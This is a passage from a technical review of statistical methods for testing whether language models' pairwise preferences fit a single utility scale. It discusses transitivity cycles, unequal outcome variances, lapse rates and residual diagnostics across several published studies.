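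Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models whose position effect would decide at least 76% of comparisons between equally attractive options. The correlation weakened to $-0.60$ for the questions (14 models left) and was only $-0.25$ for the professional tasks (13 models left, $p = 0.42$). They still prefer the unfiltered results, arguing that intransitive choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is reasonable if the concern is how a model will behave when someone relies on its choices. But the cause matters when testing whether the outcomes lie on one scale, because an analyst can remove much of a position effect by asking in both orders.

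### Films with similar scores

Jee and Shaw compared each model with its own fitted scale. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral, with five runs of 4,000 film comparisons per model. Each run first compared a broad range of films, then paired films with similar fitted scores, and finally concentrated on the top quarter of the ranking. The models' cycle rates, which ranged from 3.8% to 12.7%, were lower than those in simulations from the Bradley-Terry fits.

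Jee and Shaw found the same pattern for moderate and strong transitivity, but this adds little evidence because the models answered at temperature 0, so most observed frequencies are probably 0 or 1. When all three frequencies in a triad are 0 or 1, the weak, moderate and strong conditions are identical. The film data support an approximate common order, but they provide almost no test of whether the noise is equal across films.

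In five-fold cross-validation, the fitted scores predicted between 68.9% and 83.0% of held-out comparisons. These accuracies are well below the 92.0% that Mazeika and colleagues report for GPT-4o, which makes sense because many of the film pairs are close. Jee and Shaw calculate that the scores reached 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy that each model's consistency allowed.

For the model with 68.9% accuracy, that ceiling can't be above about 84%. Yet every model gave its majority answer at least 95.9% of the time when Jee and Shaw repeated an identical prompt, so something other than run-to-run variation must have changed the answers between comparisons of the same two films. The most likely cause is the order of the options, which they randomised on every query. If so, some of the remaining cycles come from the order of the options and not from the films.

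### Which triads count

Buchanan and Foster report near-perfect transitivity in eleven of twelve models that chose between financial assets, each described only by an expected return and a standard deviation. After correcting for option order, they scored a triad as consistent if the third choice agreed with the order implied by the first two. The eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so 14.3% of its scored triads were cycles.

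Buchanan and Foster score a triad only when the first two choices form a chain, such as $x$ over $y$ and $y$ over $z$. They exclude triads where a model picks $x$ over $y$ and $z$ over $y$, because either choice between $x$ and $z$ is then consistent with an order. Coin flips would produce cycles in half of the scored triads, compared with a quarter of all triads.

The choice probabilities for the seven open-weight models come from the logits, so sampling noise can't explain their cycles. Six of these models had at least one cycle, and Qwen 3 8B had the highest rate among them, at 4.3% of scored triads. Strictly, each cycle means that no single ranking fits the model's choices on those prompts, although the assets involved may be so nearly tied that tiny shifts in the logits decide the choice. Haiku's higher rate comes from sampled answers, so it may include some noise.

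Consistency is also easier to achieve here than in most preference studies, because a model that weighs return against risk by any fixed formula will pass the test. A formula with one parameter for risk aversion and one for the scale of the logits explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds. The result is therefore weak evidence of how consistently models choose between outcomes without common units, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty.

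Cycles seem to be more common when models judge long texts. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) asked three models which of two long answers to a question was better. They repeated each comparison three times at temperature 0 and used the majority answer. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Jahan and colleagues also treat a triad as untestable when its first two choices don't form a chain. If their reported cycle rates cover only testable triads, they are higher than the rates among all triads. If the labels A, B and C are arbitrary, a triad without a cycle forms a chain only when B ranks in the middle, which happens one time in three, whereas a cycle always forms one. A rate of 15.3% among testable triads then corresponds to about 5.7% of all triads, and 4.7% to about 1.6%.

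| Study | Cycle rate | Triads counted | Rate for coin flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mazeika and colleagues, largest models | below 1% | random sample | 25% |
| Jee and Shaw | 3.8% to 12.7% | all with three answered pairs | 25% |
| Buchanan and Foster | 0% to 4.3%; Claude 4.5 Haiku 14.3% | first two choices form a chain | 50% |
| Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% to 15.3% | apparently the same | 50% |

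Jahan and colleagues don't compare their rates with what noise alone would produce. Many of the answers were probably close in quality, since each model agreed with the human choice only 68% to 69% of the time. Noisy choices among three answers of similar quality can easily form a cycle, so these rates are weak evidence against a single order of quality.

### Gambles and Bayes factors

The 2025 benchmark by Song and colleagues used gambles from earlier psychology studies that looked for cycles in people's choices. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning \$4.00. Neighbouring gambles differ so little in probability that a person may choose the larger prize, but between distant gambles the same person may choose the better chance of winning. Switching between these two rules can produce a cycle.

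Song and colleagues tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of five gambles, in six number formats. Each model answered every pair 20 times per format, in both orders with each of ten random seeds, for 60,000 answers in total. They computed both Bayes factors, for weak transitivity and for a mixture of rankings, for each of the 300 combinations of model, set and format.

Only 11 of the 600 factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten against the mixture and one against weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct models, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole group.

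Weak transitivity failed only once, in Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is direct evidence that no single order describes the majority choices in that case. The mixture failed there too. In the other nine cases, the mixture failed without substantial evidence against weak transitivity. These nine cases count against every random-utility model, including those with unequal variances, although one order could still describe the majority choices.

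The rarity of violations doesn't show that a model is comparing the gambles, because a model can satisfy the mixture condition while ignoring them. Suppose it always picks the gamble listed first. When the analyst pools the two orders, each gamble in a pair has 10 wins out of 20. The Bayes factor for weak transitivity is then exactly 1, which is inconclusive, because each true probability is as likely to be above one half as below it. But the Bayes factor for the mixture condition is about 19, close to its maximum of 20, because drawing all rankings equally often also gives a probability of one half for every pair.

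By contrast, a model that makes the same transitive choice 20 times out of 20 gets the maximum factor for weak transitivity, about 8.5, and a lower factor for the mixture. Song and colleagues found that the base models' choices consistently favoured the mixture, and that Llama 3 70B Instruct was the only model whose choices did not generally favour it. The base models' results could be explained by answers that were hesitant or driven by the position of the options. Strong support for a mixture is therefore not evidence that a model has coherent preferences, or even that it responds to the options.

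### Shortfalls with wording and order held fixed

Chawla and colleagues used the mean strong-transitivity deficit, described in the previous section, to test seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models had to say which US city has more people, which isotope has the longer half-life, which joke is funnier, and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

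The table shows the excess deficit, which is the observed value minus the simulated average. Each entry is the median over eight conditions, one for each combination of wording and option order.

| Model | City populations | Half-lives | Jokes | Moral dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.0002 | not reported | 0.0172 | 0.0859 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0112 | 0.0308 | 0.0113 | 0.0329 |
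| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0167 | 0.0192 | 0.0115 | 0.0259 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.0168 | 0.0214 | 0.0240 | 0.0776 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0303 | 0.0551 | 0.0379 | 0.0393 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.0241 | 0.0414 | 0.0275 | 0.0864 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.0633 | 0.0771 | 0.0577 | 0.0924 |

The excess was positive in all eight conditions for all 27 combinations of model and task. Every p-value was at most 0.05, and most were 0.001, the lowest that Chawla and colleagues report. Mixing wordings or option orders therefore can't fully explain the excess. A position effect could still contribute. Within a condition, the same outcome in each pair always comes first, and the fitted curve depends only on the gap in average win rates, so it can't account for a bonus for coming first. Suppose three outcomes have scores of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, the lower-scoring one in each pair always comes first, and coming first adds 1 to the log-odds.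 The outcome at 0 then usually beats the one at 0.6, which usually beats the one at 1.2, which usually beats the one at 0. Pooling the two orders largely cancels such a bonus. The pooled test also rejects equal noise in nearly every case, but it mixes wordings.

Qwen 3.6 35B's excess of 0.0002 on city populations is statistically significant but far too small to matter. OLMo 3 7B's excess of 0.0924 on the moral dilemmas means that, averaged over all triads, $p(x,z)$ falls short by about nine percentage points more than the simulations predict. That average could come from a moderate shortfall in most triads or a very large one in a few.

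The excess depends at least as much on the task as on the model, so a single coherence score per model would hide differences between tasks. Qwen 3.6 35B has the smallest excess in the table on one task and one of the largest on the moral dilemmas, which produced the largest excess for six of the seven models. Size seems to help in some tasks, since OLMo 3 7B, the smallest model, has the largest excess in every column. But on the moral dilemmas, the largest model has a larger excess than four smaller ones.

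Chawla and colleagues also report raw violation rates. With all prompts pooled, 42% of DeepSeek-R1 14B's city triads violate strong transitivity, as do 40% of Qwen 2.5 14B's and 12% of Gemma 4 31B's. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 5.7% for DeepSeek-R1's cities and doesn't explain the difference. These rates aren't comparable to cycle rates, because a triad can violate strong transitivity without forming a cycle. For example, a model that chooses A over B with frequency 0.99, B over C with 0.99 and A over C with 0.98 violates strong transitivity, although the order is clear and the shortfall could easily be noise.

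The test used by Chawla and colleagues can at most rule out a single scale with *equal* noise, which is weaker than their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the inconsistencies. The deficit can be large even when there are no cycles. The earlier triad of the horse, the kayak and the pleasant surprise has a clear order but a shortfall of 0.23. If a quarter of all triads were like this one and the rest had no shortfall, the cycle rate would be zero, but the mean deficit would be 0.058, larger than 21 of the 27 entries in the table.

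The low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found and the deficits that Chawla and colleagues found could therefore both be true of the same model. The deficits would count against a single order only if they came with more cycles than noise predicts, and the table of fixed-condition results doesn't report cycles. The runaway-car cycle in GPT-OSS 20B's choices is some evidence against a single order, but it is one triad out of 19,600, picked as an illustration. Unequal variances remain a possible explanation of the deficits.

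## When do unequal outcome variances explain the misfit, and when do they hide it?

An analyst can check for each outcome whether unequal variances explain the deficits Chawla and colleagues found, because a variance can distort an outcome's choice probabilities in only one way.

### What a variance does to one outcome's comparisons

The unequal-variance Thurstone model divides the gap between two means by the standard deviation of the difference between the two draws. This divisor is always positive, so $p(x,y)$ is above one half exactly when $\mu(x)$ is above $\mu(y)$, whatever the variances are. Raising $\sigma(x)$ increases the divisor in every comparison that includes $x$, which moves those probabilities toward one half without crossing it. An equal-variance fit that places $x$ correctly will therefore overpredict how often $x$ wins against outcomes below it and underpredict how often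 it wins against outcomes above it.

No variance can make $x$ usually beat $y$ and usually lose to $z$ if $y$ has a higher mean than $z$. Beating $y$ requires $\mu(x)>\mu(y)$, and losing to $z$ requires $\mu(z)>\mu(x)$, so $z$ would need a higher mean than $y$. A large variance can therefore explain an outcome whose choice probabilities are closer to one half than expected but still on the expected side of it, though it can't explain one that usually beats some outcomes ranked above it and usually loses to some ranked below it. When $y$ also usually beats $z$, the three outcomes form a cycle. *How AI Systems Think About Education* found only 22 cycles in 10,000 random triads from GPT-5.1's choices between teaching scenarios, so such reversals must be rare there.

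The diagnostic requires a ranking of the outcomes, which a Bradley-Terry fit can get wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to equally sampled pairs ranks outcomes by their average win rate. High variance pulls an outcome's average win rate toward one half, so a noisy outcome near the top of the scale can be ranked too low.

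Suppose five ordinary outcomes have means of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, and $x$ has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 5. Then $x$ beats the outcome at 3 in 54% of answers, but Bradley-Terry ranks $x$ lower because its average win rate is 0.61, compared with 0.67 for the outcome at 3. This looks like a reversal, since $x$ beats an outcome ranked above it. However, $x$ doesn't lose to anything ranked below it, so moving it up one place removes the contradiction, whereas no position for $x$ would remove a real reversal.

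Flattened outcomes also produce many apparent reversals by chance. With 20 answers, an outcome whose true win rate is 54% will win fewer than half about 28% of the time. It is safer to pool the answers against several neighbouring outcomes before deciding whether the win rate is above or below one half.

### Four models of the noise

An analyst can fit a series of models that differ only in their assumptions about noise. The simplest is the common-variance model, which *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the classical Thurstone–Mosteller model. The others add a lapse rate, a variance for each outcome, or correlations between outcomes.

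| Noise model | Free parameters for $N$ outcomes | For 500 outcomes | Pairs that it flattens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common variance | $N-1$ | 499 | none |
| Common variance with a lapse rate | $N$ | 500 | all pairs, in the same proportion |
| One variance per outcome | $2N-2$ | 998 | all pairs that include a noisy outcome |
| Correlated noise, unrestricted | $N-2+N(N-1)/2$ | 125,248 | pairs whose utilities do not rise and fall together |

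None of these models can explain a reversal, because in all of them the outcome with the higher utility wins at least half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid point out that normal-noise models and models with random lapses are special cases of the moderate utility model, which has this property.

With a lapse rate $\alpha$, the language model answers a share $\alpha$ of questions by coin flip, which changes its probability of choosing the better outcome from $p$ to $\alpha/2+(1-\alpha)p$. This probability cannot exceed $1-\alpha/2$, however far apart the outcomes are. A large outcome variance imposes no such ceiling. The table shows the probability of choosing the better outcome at three distances between the means, with all standard deviations equal to 1 unless stated otherwise.

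| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common variance | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lapse rate of 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| One of the two outcomes has a standard deviation of 3 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The lapse rate hardly affects choice probabilities for close pairs but caps them at 0.90 for all distant pairs. The outcome variance flattens them mostly at small and medium distances, and only in comparisons with the noisy outcome. A ceiling throughout the choice matrix therefore suggests lapses, while flattening confined to one row and its matching column suggests that one outcome has a larger variance.

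A model that gives each outcome its own variance can also represent lapses as variance. If the best outcome wins 90% of its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike, the model can reproduce this by giving it a very high mean and a very large standard deviation, so that the differences between its rivals hardly matter. It can reproduce a similar pattern of losses for the worst outcome with a very low mean and a very large standard deviation. Fitted standard deviations that grow toward both ends of the scale may therefore reflect lapses, not vague outcomes.

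Chawla and colleagues add a lapse rate because language models often respond to difficult ethical cases with a refusal to choose or a statement that the choice is random. The formula doesn't quite match this reason, since it makes lapses equally common in easy and hard comparisons. If the random choices happen mainly in close dilemmas, where the probabilities are already near one half, they will hardly change the choice matrix and won't create a ceiling.

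The unrestricted correlated model has more parameters than there are pairs, since 500 outcomes form only 124,750 pairs. An analyst has to simplify it, for example by adding one random draw per topic that raises or lowers every outcome in the topic. With 30 topics, this adds 30 parameters to the common-variance model. The shared draw cancels when both outcomes come from the same topic, so it moves choice probabilities toward 50% only for pairs from different topics. If the shared draws have a standard deviation of 2, those pairs have the same probabilities as the bottom row of the table. Larger outcome variances would also move probabilities toward 50% within a topic, so an analyst can use same-topic pairs to tell the two models apart.

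To compare the models, the analyst can hold out whole pairs, fit each model to the rest and compute the log loss on the held-out answers. Fitting a variance to noise worsens predictions for new pairs, so extra parameters don't guarantee a lower loss. The analyst should also compute the loss for each outcome. Each outcome in a list of 100 appears in only 2% of the pairs, so even a large improvement in its predictions barely changes the average over all pairs.

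### Which answers determine a variance

 

The analyst must fix a scale as well as a zero, because multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive number changes no prediction. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) explains that the better option always wins as the noise shrinks to zero, and that every choice approaches an even split as the noise grows without limit. Predictions depend on the size of the noise relative to the gaps between means, so a standard deviation of 3 is uninformative unless the analyst also reports the spread of the means or the other standard deviations.

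Some answers give much more information about a variance than others. If two means are equal, the model predicts a choice probability of one half for any variance, so even thousands of answers to that pair give no information about it. For a known gap between the means, an answer is most informative when the true probability is about 0.94. It then gives about 15 times as much information about the divisor as an answer to a pair whose probability is 0.60.

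The adaptive sampling procedure that Mazeika and colleagues use favours pairs with similar fitted means. These pairs are good for ordering the outcomes but the least useful for estimating their variances.

Outcomes that win or lose nearly every comparison are also hard to fit, because a more extreme mean can offset a larger standard deviation. Suppose $x$ wins all 20 answers against each of three outcomes with means of $-1$, 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1. The probability of this record is about 95% if $x$ has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 99% if it has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4, so the data can't distinguish the two descriptions.

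Cattelan notes that even the standard Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models give an infinite score to an outcome that wins every comparison, and describes penalties that keep the score finite. A penalty can also keep a variance finite, but then the penalty largely determines the estimate. With four outcomes, the unequal-variance model has six free parameters and there are only six pairs, so having more pairs than parameters requires at least five outcomes.

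### A mouse with two meanings

Suppose a list of gifts includes "You receive a mouse". The language model treats this as a computer mouse in half of its answers, with a mean utility of 2, and as a pet in the other half, with a mean of $-2$. Nine other gifts have means from $-4$ to 4, and all standard deviations are 1. The table shows how often the mouse wins against five of the gifts, and what two fits predict if the other gifts' parameters are known.

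| Mean of the other gift | Mouse wins | Equal-variance fit | Unequal-variance fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $-4$ | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| $-2$ | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Both fits give the mouse a mean of 0, so they have the same accuracy. The unequal-variance fit also gives it a standard deviation of about 2.4, which lowers the average log loss over the nine gifts from 0.56 to 0.47, the best possible value to two decimal places.

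This is an excellent fit by any usual standard, but its parameters are easy to misread. The item has two clear meanings, and the language model never treats the mouse as a middling gift, so it would be wrong to read the mean of 0 as a middling value or the large standard deviation as a sign of a vague description. The largest remaining error is about 0.04, against gifts with means of $-1$ and 1, and detecting it reliably would take about 1,200 answers to one of those pairs. Replacing the item with "a computer mouse" and "a pet mouse" would test for ambiguity with far fewer answers. If the two new items have means that are far apart and ordinary variances, ambiguity caused the large standard deviation.

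The same ambiguity can produce a reversal. Suppose the language model interprets "mouse" as a computer mouse when the other option is a keyboard, and as a pet when the other option is a hamster. If the keyboard has a mean utility of 1 and the hamster a mean utility of $-1$, the mouse beats the keyboard 76% of the time and loses to the hamster 76% of the time. The keyboard beats the hamster 92% of the time, so the three majority preferences form a cycle.

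No variance can reproduce this reversal, but a larger one still improves the fit. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fit predicts that the mouse will beat the keyboard only 24% of the time, and the log loss for that pair is 1.15. Raising the standard deviation moves the prediction toward one half and the log loss toward 0.69, which is above the best possible value of 0.55. The fit improves only because its wrong predictions become less confident. An analyst should therefore check for reversals even when outcome variances reduce the held-out log loss.

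### Is a large variance an explanation or a symptom?

It is reasonable to treat unequal variances as an ordinary part of a random-utility account. The outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues use include receiving \$10 and receiving ownership of "a popular domain name". The value of \$10 is clear, while a domain name could be worth very little or a fortune, so equal variances would be surprising. If the fitted variances follow differences like this and improve predictions for new pairs, the outcomes still lie on one scale, and we should expect failures of strong transitivity.

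A large variance can be treated as a symptom because many different causes push an outcome's choice probabilities toward one half. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the identity of the judge or the criterion the judge applied. In their simulation, each option has a value $a$ between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 have a utility of $a$, while a hidden coin flip gives the others a utility of either $2a$ or 0. A model that estimates a mean and a variance for each option correctly assigns large variances to the options above 0.8. A standard Bradley-Terry fit places these options far too low because it ranks options by their average win rate. An option at 0.9 therefore ties with one at 0.4, since both win half of their comparisons.

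Siththaranjan and colleagues then tested the idea on human judgments of chatbot replies. Raters had judged some pairs of replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained a language model to predict a mean and a variance for each reply, and measured the share of the total variation in utility that came from differences between the means:

$$r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]}{\operatorname{Var}[\mu]+\operatorname{average}[\sigma^2]}.$$

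This share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data, which did not record which criterion applied. The extra variance had a known cause, the unrecorded criterion, and did not come from vague replies. Part of the drop may have another source, since the two sets contain different conversations. $r^2$ also depends on the assumed shape of the noise. With a flexible distribution instead of a normal one, the three values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so $r^2$ is useful only for comparing fits that assume the same noise distribution.

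An example from Chawla and colleagues shows how a variance could hide something similar in a language model's choices. They fitted several orderings at once to DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgments of which US city has more people. Denver, the 19th largest US city, came third in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in the ordering with the most weight. A fit with one scale and a separate variance for each outcome would probably put Denver near the middle with a large variance. Its mean might be close to the correct rank, although none of these three orderings puts Denver there.

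Counting each refusal as half a vote for each option can also produce a misleading variance. If a language model refuses 30% of the questions in every comparison that includes a particular outcome, that outcome can't win more than 85% of the votes. The fit may then assign it a large variance, even if every usable answer favours it.

### What published fits report

Published studies report almost nothing about the variances they estimate. Mazeika and colleagues fit a variance for each of 500 outcomes, but they compare only the means when they check stability across languages, wordings and temperatures. They also train simple linear models, called probes, to predict each outcome's mean and variance from a language model's internal activations. They judge the probes by accuracy, which depends only on the order of the means, so that score doesn't test the variances either.

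Nutter and colleagues avoid the problem by setting every standard deviation to 1. This is reasonable because their 12,500 adaptively chosen comparisons of 500 items would give poor estimates of separate variances. But with the standard deviations fixed, the fit can only represent flatter choice probabilities by changing the means. If further training makes a language model less consistent about one item near the top of the scale, the fit will tend to move that item toward the middle, as if the model had come to favour it less.

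No study discussed so far compares a common variance with outcome-specific variances by held-out log loss. Chawla and colleagues come closest. Their test on held-out pairs includes a mixture of orderings and a Bradley-Terry scale with a lapse rate, but not a single scale with outcome-specific variances, so it can't show whether that simpler model would have predicted the choices as well as the mixture did. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise.

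Readers can misinterpret fitted means when the variances aren't reported. *How AI Systems Think About Education* fits a mean and a variance for each of 144 scenarios but reports only the means. The lowest mean, $-9.65$, is for a scenario that portrays Western culture as superior, and the next lowest, $-6.89$, is for one that portrays society's problems as unsolvable. Autenrieth calls the $-9.65$ notable and suggests that it may reflect training against cultural bias. But means and variances are hardest to separate for scenarios at the ends of the scale, and GPT-5.1 gave the same answer all ten times in 74% of all pairs. If the lowest scenario had a standard deviation of 2 and all the others had one of 1, it would be slightly *more* likely than the next lowest to beat a scenario with a mean of 0.

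## Do the residuals gather around particular outcomes or topics?

When a fitted scale mispredicts some choices, the errors may be concentrated in one outcome or topic, or spread across the whole list. Averaging the residuals for each outcome can't distinguish these cases in a Bradley-Terry fit, because the fitting procedure makes every average zero.

### Why the averages are zero

A maximum-likelihood fit chooses the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Raising $s(x)$ slightly changes the log-likelihood at a rate equal to the observed wins of $x$ minus its predicted wins. At the maximum that rate is zero, so for every outcome $x$

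$$\sum_y n_{xy}\,r(x,y)=0,\qquad r(x,y)=f(x,y)-\hat p(x,y),$$

where $n_{xy}$ is the number of answers for the pair. If all pairs have the same number of answers, the plain residuals sum to zero too. An outcome that wins more often than predicted in some pairs must win less often than predicted in others.

The same happens with topics. Add up the equation over all outcomes in topic $A$. Each pair inside the topic appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves only the pairs that cross into other topics. Let $R(A,B)$ be the sum of $n_{xy}\,r(x,y)$ over pairs with $x$ in $A$ and $y$ in $B$. With two topics, $R(A,B)=0$. With three,

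$$R(A,B)+R(A,C)=0,\quad R(B,A)+R(B,C)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad R(A,B)=R(B,C)=R(C,A).$$

If money beats animals more often than the fit predicts, animals must beat books and books must beat money more often than predicted, each by the same excess. A general preference for money doesn't show up in these residual sums, because the fit accounts for it by giving every money outcome a higher score.

The constraint is weaker when there are more topics. The outcome set that Mazeika and colleagues use has 30 categories, which form 435 pairs, and the residual sums for 406 of those pairs are free to vary. A table of residuals by topic pair is then worth looking at, although each row still adds up to zero.

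The equal-variance Thurstone model has a similar constraint, but on weighted residuals. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.99 counts about 1.7 times as much as an evenly matched one, so the unweighted averages are close to zero but not exactly zero. A penalty that pulls scores toward the middle also makes the averages slightly positive for the highest-scoring outcomes and slightly negative for the lowest. The constraint doesn't apply exactly to residuals on held-out pairs, but they will also average close to zero if the analyst holds out pairs at random.

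These zeros can occur even when the fit has large errors. Suppose a language model picks a better horse over a plain horse 90% of the time and a better kayak over a plain kayak 90% of the time, but picks each option half the time when choosing between any horse and any kayak. With the same number of answers for each pair, the Bradley-Terry fit is as follows.

| Pair | Observed | Fitted | Residual |
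| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better horse over plain horse | 0.90 | 0.70 | $+0.20$ |
| Better kayak over plain kayak | 0.90 | 0.70 | $+0.20$ |
| Better horse over plain kayak | 0.50 | 0.70 | $-0.20$ |
| Better kayak over plain horse | 0.50 | 0.70 | $-0.20$ |
| Better horse over better kayak | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Plain horse over plain kayak | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Four of the six predictions are off by 20 percentage points, but the residuals sum to zero for each outcome and for the comparisons between horses and kayaks.

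### Finding the outcomes involved

Squaring the residuals before summing them for each outcome stops positive and negative ones from cancelling. Suppose there are 50 outcomes with 20 answers per pair, and the fit overpredicts one outcome's win rate by 0.1 against about half of its opponents and underpredicts it by 0.1 against the rest. If the probabilities are near one half, that outcome's squared Pearson residuals average about 1.8 instead of 1. They sum to about 88 over its 49 pairs, compared with about 49 from sampling noise alone, with a standard deviation of 10. Each opponent is in only one of those pairs, which adds about 0.8 to its own total, so the poorly fitted outcome stands out.

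A poorly fitting outcome is harder to spot when there are several, because the comparisons that fit badly also distort the scores. To deal with this, Xu, Yan and Yao (2014), in *Fast Adaptive Algorithm for Robust Evaluation of Quality of Experience*, alternate between fitting scores to the comparisons they currently trust and using the residuals to decide again which comparisons to leave out. They use the method to discard careless human ratings. An analyst of a language model would keep the list of discarded pairs and count how often each outcome or topic appears on it.

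Singh and Davidov also suggest checking a suspected group by fitting scores for the remaining outcomes twice, once with the group in the data and once without it. If one scale holds throughout, the two sets of scores should differ only by noise. They don't develop this check into a test, but they do develop a test that compares the average squared residual inside the group with the average over all pairs. In their simulations with 200 items, they built cycles into a group of six and compared a random third of all pairs once each. The test detected the misfit 31% of the time, from about five comparisons within the group. That is impressive for so little data, but the simulations assumed that the six items to suspect were already known. Singh and Davidov think that finding such a group may be as hard as detecting the misfit.

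The analyst can also measure how often each outcome appears in the triads that violate some condition. With $N$ outcomes, each outcome belongs to a share $3/N$ of all triads, which is 6% for 50 outcomes. If an outcome appears in much more than 6% of the violating triads, the violations gather around it. However, outcomes with many close neighbours appear in more violations by chance. The parametric bootstrap accounts for this if the analyst recomputes the share for every outcome in each simulated data set.

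An analyst who picks out the worst of 50 outcomes should compare it with the worst of 50 in each simulation, not with a typical one. Basketball results illustrate the risk of singling out the worst cases. Singh and Davidov tested nine NBA seasons, rejected a single scale in every one, and listed the teams that took part in cycles. A listed team had a 51% chance of being listed again the next season, compared with 39% for an unlisted team, so being listed was a weak predictor. Because a fixed language model doesn't change the way teams do between seasons, real misfit in its choices ought to recur. The analyst can use half of the answers to pick out suspect outcomes and the other half to test them.

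### Denver, Louisville and Detroit

The clearest published cases come from a task in which Chawla and colleagues asked models which of two US cities has more people. The orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers rank Denver very differently. Orderings that place it third have a combined weight of 41%, but the single ordering with the most weight places it 41st. Denver's scores across the orderings span about 25 units of log-odds, whereas a gap of 3 between two cities corresponds to a 95% win rate.

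Denver is also over-represented among the violations. Of the triads that contain it, 13.8% violate strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triads. With 50 cities, Denver therefore appears in about 162 of roughly 1,117 violating triads, or 14.5%, compared with the 6% expected if violations were spread evenly across cities. Denver is the most striking case, but removing it would only lower the overall rate from 5.7% to about 5.2%, so most of the misfit doesn't involve it.

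The misfit arises because DeepSeek-R1's answers treat Denver as huge in some comparisons and as small in others. If the model always treated Denver as the third largest city, one scale would fit its answers well, even though it would put Denver in the wrong place. If the orderings describe the answers correctly, Denver wins roughly 40% of the time against nearly every city between the two extremes, large or fairly small. A single scale with equal noise can't produce such a plateau, and its errors against larger and smaller cities cancel in the average. A very large variance for Denver could produce a similar pattern, so the residuals show where the misfit is but not what causes it.

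Qwen 2.5 14B shows the same pattern for Louisville, the 24th largest city. That model's fitted scores correlate only weakly with population, so it probably misplaces many other cities too. DeepSeek-R1 also inflates Detroit, by different amounts in different orderings. Detroit had about 1.85 million residents in 1950 and has roughly a third of that now, so text from different decades might support different answers, though Chawla and colleagues don't test this.

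They report that the cities with the highest violation rates are also the ones on which the fitted orderings disagree most. This is weaker support for the orderings than it seems, because the orderings and the violation rates come from the same answers. A city that causes many violations tends to get different positions in different orderings, whatever the reason for the violations.

### Testing for topics

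Misfit can also involve groups of outcomes. When Chawla and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the runaway-car dilemmas by average win rate, they saw blocks of items whose choices did not follow the sorted order. Each item combines a kind of person with a crossing signal, so an analyst could check whether the items in a block share a kind of person, a signal or neither.

One test gives pairs within a topic and pairs across topics their own slopes:

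$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{1-p(x,y)}=\begin{cases}\beta_{\text{within}}\,[s(x)-s(y)] & \text{same topic}\\ \beta_{\text{cross}}\,[s(x)-s(y)] & \text{different topics.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s$ denotes the scores from the ordinary fit. If one Bradley-Terry scale is right, both slopes are close to 1. In the example with horses and kayaks, the within-topic slope is 2.6 and the cross-topic slope is 0. The fitted scale is a compromise that understates score differences within topics and overstates them across topics.

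The within-topic and cross-topic slopes depend on each other. Each outcome's residuals sum to zero, and multiplying each sum by the outcome's score and adding the results shows that the residuals weighted by their score gaps also sum to zero over the whole data set. If the within-topic slope is above 1, the cross-topic slope must therefore be below 1. Comparing the slopes shows that the two kinds of pair differ, but not which kind is anomalous.

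A lapse rate can look like a topic effect. Lapses cap the choice probabilities of pairs that are far apart in utility, so if outcomes on different topics tend to be further apart, lapses alone will lower the cross-topic slope. Comparing pairs with similar fitted utility gaps removes most of this problem.

Another test fits utilities to either cross-topic or within-topic pairs and uses them to predict the other kind. Predicting within-topic pairs is simpler, because cross-topic comparisons link all the outcomes and fix every score. In the example, the cross-topic comparisons give all four outcomes the same score, which predicts an even split between the two horses. The log loss for that pair is then 0.69, when the best possible value is 0.33. Predicting cross-topic pairs takes an extra step, since comparisons among horses and comparisons among kayaks don't determine the distance between the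 two groups. The analyst has to estimate one constant per topic from some of the cross-topic pairs and predict the rest. In both directions, the fair benchmark is a fit to the same number of randomly selected pairs, because any scale predicts worse when it is fitted to less data.

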